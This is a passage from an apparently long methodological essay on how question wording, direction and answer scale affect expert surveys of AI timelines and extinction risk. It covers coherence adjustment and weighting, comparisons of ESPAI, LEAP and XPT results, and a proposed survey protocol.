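Both estimates also depend on the assumption that catastrophe would immediately follow HLMI. If catastrophe came 10 years after HLMI, the 20-year risk would depend on the chance of HLMI within 10 years, and the two estimates would fall to 1.2% and 0.5%. A delay therefore lowers both estimates but increases the ratio between them.

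The calculation also assumes that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Many people who worry about AI would disagree, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. In the survey of attendees at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, those who gave earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) tended to give higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

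Suppose HLMI is certain to arrive at some point, and the risk is 8% if it arrives within 20 years and 3% if it arrives later. A 50% chance of arrival within 20 years gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 3%, or 5.5%. A 30% chance gives 4.5%. The direction of the timing question would then affect even the estimate without a deadline, though by much less than it affects the estimate for the next ten years.

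### Using contradictions to adjust and weight answers

Giving everyone equal weight ignores whether people contradict themselves, which is a clue to the quality of their answers. Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, point out that simple averaging works properly only if each expert is coherent and answers every question. One remedy for incoherent answers, coherence adjustment, changes a person's answers just enough to make them consistent. Another, coherence weighting, gives less influence to people whose answers needed larger changes.

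Imagine an expert who gives a 6% chance of extinction through misuse of AI, a 3% chance of extinction through loss of control, and a 12% chance of extinction through one or the other. If the two causes can't both be responsible, the last figure should be the sum of the others. The closest coherent set is 7%, 4% and 11%, because each answer moves by one point. The distance between the two sets, usually written ι, is

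ι = √(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.017.

For contradictions like this one, adjustment reduces the total squared error of the three answers however events turn out, but for rare events the guaranteed reduction can be tiny. Here it is only ι², or 0.0003. If no extinction happens, for example, the total falls from 0.0189 to 0.0186.

An analyst can weight each expert's answers by e^(−βι), where a larger β penalises contradictions more. An expert with no contradictions gets a weight of 1. The expert above would get 0.84 if β is 10 and 0.18 if β is 100.

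The measured gains in accuracy come from forecasts about subjects other than AI milestones or catastrophe. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that removing each person's contradictions made their forecasts more accurate, and that pooling across people improved them further. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) analyzes nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility was significantly more accurate than adjusting the answers without weights. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) reports two other studies, in which adjustment and weighting together improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

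Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, separated the two effects by comparing weighted and unweighted averages of answers they had already adjusted. In one task, 58 students judged statements about questions such as whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. In the other, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% in the first task and 38.0% in the second. These are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size, so a survey team that has to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

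Coherence can indicate accuracy for different reasons. In the turtle task, people needed the rules of probability to reach the right answer. In the quiz, someone who knew about Armstrong would answer all the related questions consistently without thinking about the rules. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, also found that more coherent people were more accurate when judging poker probabilities. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is unlike these tasks, because nobody knows the answer and the rules of probability can't supply it.

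People can also be consistent and wrong. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was consistent but inaccurate. Under the weighting that penalized inconsistency most, some larger groups did slightly worse than smaller ones because they were more likely to include one of these participants. People who confidently believe a wrong answer cause the same problem.

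Coherence weighting also works poorly when some people think catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a sceptic gives 0.1% for each of two causes of extinction but 2% for either, ten times their sum. A worried expert gives 30% and 20% for the causes and 45% for either, a much smaller contradiction in relative terms. But ι measures absolute differences, so it is about 0.010 for the sceptic and 0.029 for the worried expert. With β at 100, the sceptic gets about six times as much weight. Used carelessly, the method could lower a group's risk estimate just because the absolute differences between small numbers are small.

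These methods can't repair the existing ESPAI results on direction, because each person answered the timing questions in only one direction. If a future survey asked both ways, an analyst would have to convert the answers to one unit before reconciling them. Suppose a researcher gives 2040 as the year with a 50% chance of HLMI but puts the chance by 2043 at 30%. If the analyst treats the first answer as a 50% probability by 2040, the nearest coherent answers are 40% for both years. This assumes that the year was right and the probability was wrong. Adjusting the year instead would produce a different curve.

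The order of correcting and combining can also matter. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares correcting each person's answers before combining them, combining them first, and doing both at once. Suppose another researcher gives 20% by 2040 and 40% by 2043. Correcting the first researcher's answers and then averaging gives 30% by 2040 and 40% by 2043. Averaging the original answers gives 35% for both years, which is coherent, so the first researcher's contradiction is hidden and never corrected.

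### Comparing surveys that asked in different directions

Surveys rarely publish results for every direction, so readers often compare answers to questions asked in different directions. The February 2026 summit survey asked for the year with a 50% chance of AGI, and the median answer was 2033. ESPAI's combined date for HLMI is 2047, which is 14 years later, but half of that forecast comes from people who gave probabilities instead of years. In the raw 2023 data, the median date for even odds was 2043 among researchers who gave years and 2063 among those who gave probabilities. The gap between the surveys is therefore 10 years when both sets of answers are years, and 30 years when the summit's years are compared with ESPAI's probabilities.

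Even the 10-year difference isn't a clean measure of disagreement between safety leaders and other AI researchers. The summit survey took place more than two years later, and its definition required AI to automate only 90% of jobs, not every task. A standard correction for direction would be unreliable too, because the effect on even-odds dates has ranged from a doubling for HLMI to no significant difference for subjective experience in AI.

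The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combined both directions in one forecast. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then asked when this would happen if it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' median probability was 80%. Assuming it happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

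LEAP's 2050 can't be compared directly with the summit's 2033, because the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall probability by 2050 is about 40%. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (50% / 80%), which falls in about 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The gap between the surveys is then about 24 years instead of 17. The 2057 figure is approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, but leaving out the condition makes LEAP's experts seem to expect AGI several years sooner than they do.

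The surveys also asked about different events. LEAP's AGI has to be commercially available and outperform very good professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The summit's definition included physical jobs, which should make it harder to meet in that respect, so the definitions don't obviously explain why the summit's date is earlier.

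LEAP panelists were also predicting what other panelists would agree on, which is a legitimate forecast but not the same as the probability of the event. Someone might expect AGI in 2045 but think that most of the panel wouldn't accept it until 2050. This difference had already caused trouble in reports of LEAP's earlier results. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the treatment of a similar question, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

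### Reporting a range

A survey team can report results from both directions without claiming to know which is right. For the 2023 HLMI forecasts, it could report that the date for even odds was 2040 among researchers who gave years, 2057 among those who gave probabilities, and 2047 when both groups were weighted equally. Since many decisions have a deadline, it could also report the probabilities for one fixed date. For 2043, the two groups' raw medians were 50% and 30%, respectively.

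The range from 2040 to 2057 isn't a confidence interval, and the right answer may lie outside it, because both directions could produce dates that are too early or both could produce dates that are too late. The team should report this range separately from sampling error, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average answer, and from the spread of individual opinions. Adamczewski also recommends giving at least two points on the combined curve, such as the dates for 20% and 80%, because a single date for 50% doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

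There is no measured range for catastrophe, but a team could publish a calculated one, such as 1.5% to 2.5% over 20 years, along with the probability, its deadline and any assumption in the question. The calculated range covers only the effect of asking about HLMI in two directions. The full range is wider if the 5% chance of catastrophe given HLMI also depends on how the survey asks for it.

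## Designing questions whose answers depend less on direction

Publishing a range shows readers how much the direction of a question mattered. A survey team can also try to reduce the effect of direction, either by showing respondents where their answers contradict each other or by choosing questions that avoid the known distortions. Most of these remedies can only make a person's answers consistent, which is much easier than making them accurate. Experiments on subjects such as the weather and general knowledge support several of them, but nobody appears to have tested them on the date of an AI catastrophe.

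Other features of a question may affect estimates more than its direction does. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when people saw examples of rare events and answered in a different format.

### Asking the same person both ways

The most direct remedy is to ask each person for both years and probabilities, then check whether all the answers fit a single curve of cumulative risk over time. If someone says the risk of catastrophe reaches 5% in 2040 but puts the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 at 3%, the survey software shows them the two answers side by side, and they decide which to change.

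ESPAI can't show how well this works, because each respondent sees only one direction. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people estimate the same quantity twice. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig published in 2009. Some participants had to imagine that their first estimate was wrong, and think about why, before estimating again. The average of a person's two estimates was more accurate in this group than among people who estimated twice without this step.

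A second question therefore seems to help most when it makes people think again. If a survey team asks when the risk will reach 5% and then immediately asks for the risk by that year, most people will repeat themselves. It's better to put other questions between the two and to ask about years people are unlikely to name.

Asking each person the question in both directions makes the survey longer, and only their first answers are free of influence from the other direction. The survey team has to save those answers before showing anyone a contradiction, or it won't be able to measure the effect of direction that it is trying to reduce.

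### Probabilities for ranges that cover every outcome

Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* describes a remedy he tested with Don Moore and Carey Morewedge for the overly narrow ranges that people name themselves. The researcher divides all possible values into ranges, leaving the lowest and highest open-ended if necessary. The respondent then gives each range a probability, and these must add up to 100%.

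In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature one month ahead in three ways. Ranges calculated from the probabilities they gave contained the true temperature significantly more often than 90% ranges that the same people named directly. They also did better than ranges built from separate estimates of a low and a high limit. In a second experiment, the method kept its advantage over directly named ranges when the researchers changed how many ranges people assigned probabilities to and how much of the scale those ranges covered.

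For an AI catastrophe, respondents might divide 100% among 2027 to 2034, 2035 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, 2100 or later, and never. This suits people who think a catastrophe will probably never happen. It also removes a source of confusion, because some ESPAI respondents seem to have divided 100% among the periods by mistake, when that was not the task.

The main drawback is that people tend to split probability evenly among the ranges. With these five ranges, an even split gives 20% to each and 80% to catastrophe. Dividing 2035 to 2049 into three shorter periods would probably raise their estimates of the risk before 2050. Researchers could reduce this bias by first asking for the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens, then having people divide only that probability among the periods. Giving random halves of the sample different periods would show how much of the bias remains.

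Haran also found that practice with the method can improve the ranges people name afterwards, even for an unrelated question. In later experiments, practice helped only when the ranges people were given conflicted with what they thought they knew, and Haran suggests that the conflict made them doubt themselves. Experts might therefore give wider ranges of years after such practice. Wider ranges would not correct a forecast that is too early at every probability, which may be true of the HLMI dates from researchers who gave years.

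### Letting a computer search for the year

A survey team can also find a person's year for a given probability without asking for a year. Winman, Hansson and Juslin did something similar with ranges in 2004. A computer showed the participant a range, the participant judged how likely it was to contain the true value, and the computer adjusted the range until the judgement matched the target probability.

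A program could find the year in which an expert thinks the risk of catastrophe reaches 5% by asking her only for probabilities. It could start by asking for the risk by 2060. If she answers 8%, it asks about 2040. If she then answers 3%, it asks about 2050, and it continues until she answers 5%.

Overconfidence nearly disappeared in those experiments, but Haran calls the improvement from methods of this kind modest and says that people became as overconfident as before once they returned to naming their own ranges. The search also takes several questions for each year. The starting year may act as an anchor, so the program should choose it at random. The program must also stop if the person thinks the risk will never reach 5%.

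For milestones, an easier fix might be to avoid asking about extreme probabilities. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. Avoiding extremes is less useful for catastrophe, because many people's probability curves stay at the bottom of the scale.

### Naming the alternative and explaining both outcomes

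A question that mentions only catastrophe leaves people to think of the alternative themselves. In 2007 Williams and Mandel found that probability judgements were more accurate when the question named both possibilities. A survey team could ask, "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2050, rather than that it won't?" But seeing both outcomes may encourage some people to start from 50%, so the team would need to test this wording on rare events before relying on it.

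In a more demanding version, respondents explain both outcomes, so that explaining the catastrophe inflates their estimates less. They could write, in random order, a few sentences on how AI might cause a catastrophe before 2050 and a few on how humanity might reach 2050 without one.

Writing takes time, and busy researchers may give up. Equal space for both outcomes could also mislead, because someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance would spend half of the exercise on it. Randomly assigning some respondents to skip the writing would show whether the exercise raises or lowers estimates.

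### Showing the total that conditional answers imply

For a conditional question, the team can ask for the chance of HLMI, the risk with HLMI and the risk without it. The software then calculates the overall risk from these answers and shows it next to the person's direct estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues had people revise only impossible answers, but showing everyone the implied figures would also catch strange ones, such as the 81% risk without HLMI that ESPAI's averages can imply.

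The calculated total may be no better than the direct estimate, since it depends on three judgements that may all be poor. People may also fix a contradiction by changing whichever number they care about least, so the team should record which answers each person changes.

### What SHELF and IDEA already do

Two established procedures for collecting expert estimates are the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). In both, experts give a low and a high limit before their best estimate. Thinking about the extremes first should help them consider more possibilities and avoid anchoring on a best guess.

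IDEA uses a four-step version in which an expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best estimate, and finally the probability that the truth lies between her limits. This combines the two directions, because she first names values and then judges a probability. But she doesn't give a second set of answers that could contradict the first.

Mandel and colleagues tested the order of the steps in three experiments with 550 people from online panels. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head or the percentage of other participants who had petted a cat in the last three days. Giving limits before a best estimate made no significant difference to the estimate's accuracy in eight of nine tests, and it didn't make people's confidence more realistic. SHELF and IDEA may still help in other ways, such as by having experts discuss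 their reasons, but asking for the limits first isn't a proven remedy.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower than the first survey's medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

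The follow-up changed both the answer scale and the information people had, and either could have lowered the estimates. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs compared scales such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000" for unlikely hazards. The scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing people comparison risks didn't weaken that effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both changes in the extinction survey probably contributed, but only an experiment that varied them separately could show how much each did.

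The scale may matter because the same chance can feel larger or smaller depending on how it is written. Pighin and colleagues (2023) describe evidence that people tend to perceive a chance as higher when it is written as "1 in X". In one experiment, more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a 3.7% chance. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, someone who considers extinction very unlikely will write a number much larger than 1,000 after "1 in". On a percentage scale, the same person may feel that 1% is already tiny.

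Asking for "1 in X" doesn't necessarily reveal what people really think. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) had people estimate how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, in four mathematically equivalent ways. For heart attacks, people who estimated deaths per 100,000 cases typically answered about 13,000 (the actual figure was about 16,000). Others estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, which is close to asking for "1 in X", and their answers implied only about 130 deaths per 100,000. The survivors question produced death rates that were too low for 17 of the 20 causes, and the largest errors overall. Most of these causes were far deadlier than 1 in 15 million, so the result doesn't show which scale is best for very rare events.

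Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives several reasons on the AI Impacts blog for doubting that the extinction result undermines researchers' 5%:

- Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of those answers stood for minuscule risks too.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. If reflection exposed the percentages as mistakes, their estimates should be much lower.
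- The effect is extreme and, as far as she knows, has appeared only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers might not be the more reliable ones.

The last reason is the strongest. The first is weaker than it looks, because the public sample's median was 5% on one scale and 1 in 15 million on the other, a difference Grace finds hard to imagine. Rounding can't explain that, but people may have had no number in mind until they saw the scale. The third reason is less persuasive because worrying about AI also leads people to think about it more.

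Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with AI experts. They may be less affected than the public because many of them already have a view on the question, and superforecasters may be less affected because they are used to working with probabilities. But even a 600-fold effect, a thousandth of the 600,000-fold effect on the public, would turn the median XPT expert's 3% for extinction from AI into 1 in 20,000.

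The closest evidence on professionals comes from psychiatry and law. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan had 191 people, mostly students, read 32 descriptions of psychiatric patients and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone. One group used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other used a scale with several options below 10% and a top option of "greater than 40%". The average judgement was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second. A second study, with forensic clinicians, replicated these findings.

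However, the two student groups ranked the patients in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.95). The typical student started calling a patient dangerous at a probability of 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, both about 60% of the way up their scales. The students seem to have had a firm sense of *relative* risk and turned it into a position on whichever scale they saw. An expert's view that AI is more dangerous than pandemics may therefore be more reliable than the probability she gives for either.

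Comparing surveys with different scales is risky for the same reason. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted ESPAI question by choosing from percentage ranges instead of typing a number. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The main cause of this difference is probably that the audience was self-selected, but the wording, date and answer scale also differed.

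### When respondents answer a different question

LEAP shows how a survey can go wrong when people are unsure what quantity to estimate. One of its first surveys, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at that time. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario being the closest match. A predicted share of votes can be very different from the probability of winning. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

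Yarrow Bouchard pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and titotal worked through the arithmetic. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is her best answer if the researchers score predictions by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. So she could give 23%, 36% or 20% while holding the same belief, depending on which question she thinks she is answering and how she expects the researchers to score it. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

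The Forecasting Research Institute made a correction and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But nobody can tell how many people answered with their own probability of that scenario instead.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question on the grounds that researchers can check in 2030 how panelists voted, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the main findings. titotal accepts that some questions need a checkable answer and suggests asking experts separately for their own probabilities and for their predictions about the panel. That seems clearly better, though it would make the survey longer.

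Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed so much progress that it could raise people's expectations. A co-author of the report replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario's level. A very different set of scenarios might have produced different answers, so choosing scenarios poses the same problem as choosing ranges of years.

The XPT team also had forecasters predict one another's answers, because nobody can score forecasts about 2100 soon. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The corresponding figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%.

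People often assume that others think as they do, and most XPT forecasters gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could predict the others well without understanding them any better. We therefore can't conclude from such predictions that people who understand the debate better see less danger. Asking forecasters to predict what a future panel will say about extinction would be even worse, since the panel could only report that it hadn't happened.

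### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 ESPAI after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought people could use almost any answer to support alarming conclusions, and he would prefer careful analysis of each risk.

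Grace replied that it is important for at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. She also pointed out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. She agrees that good quantitative models would be better than guesses, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses until such models exist.

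Dietterich is right that some questions assume HLMI, but this can't explain ESPAI's highest estimates, which came from the extinction questions that didn't. His objection is stronger if it means that naming extinction makes people take it more seriously. AI Impacts randomly chose who saw the everyday risks first, so it could check whether those people gave lower estimates of extinction. It could also tell a random group that answers of 0% are welcome, or ask them first how likely AI is to *prevent* human extinction.

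Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey didn't say how extinction would happen. Naming a cause could raise the headline figure, since the median was higher when AI Impacts specified loss of control.

### A worked protocol for "catastrophe before 2050"

A survey in early 2027 could combine most of these remedies. Suppose 1,600 researchers take part, and all of them see catastrophe defined as AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each researcher gives their own estimate, not a prediction of what others will say.

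1. A random half give the years by which the risk reaches 1%, 5% and 10%, with "never" as an option. The other half give the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, then divide it among 2027–2034, 2035–2049, 2050–2099, and 2100 or later.
2. Everyone forecasts some AI milestones with deadlines in 2028, partly to take their minds off their first answers.
3. Everyone answers the catastrophe questions in the other direction.
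4. Everyone gives the chance of HLMI before 2050, and the risk of catastrophe before 2050 with and without it.
5. Everyone briefly explains one route to catastrophe and one route to a safe 2050, in random order.
6. The software shows each person any contradictions. People can change any answer or leave the contradiction in place.

Explanations come late so that they can't affect the comparison between directions. The team should test the "1 in X" format on a separate random sample, because an effect as large as the one in the public survey would hide any other effects.

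The table shows one invented respondent's answers and two ways she could make them consistent. It adds up her probabilities for the separate periods.

| Question | First answers | If she trusts her years | If she trusts her probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the risk reaches 1% | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year the risk reaches 5% | 2040 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Year the risk reaches 10% | 2060 | 2060 | 2150 |
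| Risk before 2035 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk before 2050 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Risk before 2100 | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Risk at any time | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Chance of HLMI before 2050 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk before 2050 with HLMI | 8% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Risk before 2050 without HLMI | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The years she gave imply a risk of at least 5% but less than 10% before 2050, but she answered 4%. They also imply at least 10% before 2100, but she answered 8%. Her conditional answers imply 0.70 × 8% + 0.30 × 1%, or 5.9%, before 2050. The software shows her all of these figures without suggesting which to keep, because many people would accept whichever one it suggested.

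She might notice that two of her three methods give more than 5%, and raise her estimate to 6%. Or she might decide that she named 2040 too hastily and that 8% was too high for the risk with HLMI, and keep her 4%. Both sets of revised answers are coherent, allowing for rounding, and the rules of probability can't show which is closer to the truth. Agreement between two of her methods isn't much evidence either, since the same mistaken belief could affect both.

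The team can measure the effect of direction without fitting any curves. In the group that started with probabilities, it calculates the share who gave a risk of 5% or more before 2050. In the group that started with years, it calculates the share who named 2049 or earlier for a 5% risk. With 800 people in each group, the comparison should reliably detect a gap of about seven percentage points. If the remedy worked, the gap should be smaller in the revised answers, though a smaller gap wouldn't show that the answers are more accurate.

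The team needs the milestones to measure accuracy. It could also ask for those forecasts in both directions, show a random half of the respondents their contradictions, and score everyone once the deadlines pass. If revision improved the forecasts, that would be a reason to prefer revised answers about catastrophe, though not a strong one, because people who are good at forecasting milestones may not be good at forecasting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the organisers hope to use XPT questions that resolve by 2030 to see whether the best forecasters over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. That comparison still wouldn't show whose view of the long-term risk is right.

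The team should publish the first answers for each direction, the revised answers, the share of people who contradicted themselves, and which answers those people changed. If most of them kept their years and raised their probabilities, for example, readers should know that this is why the revised estimate is higher. The team should also publish the exact wording, the question order and the anonymous individual answers, so that anyone who would weight the two directions differently can redo the calculation.
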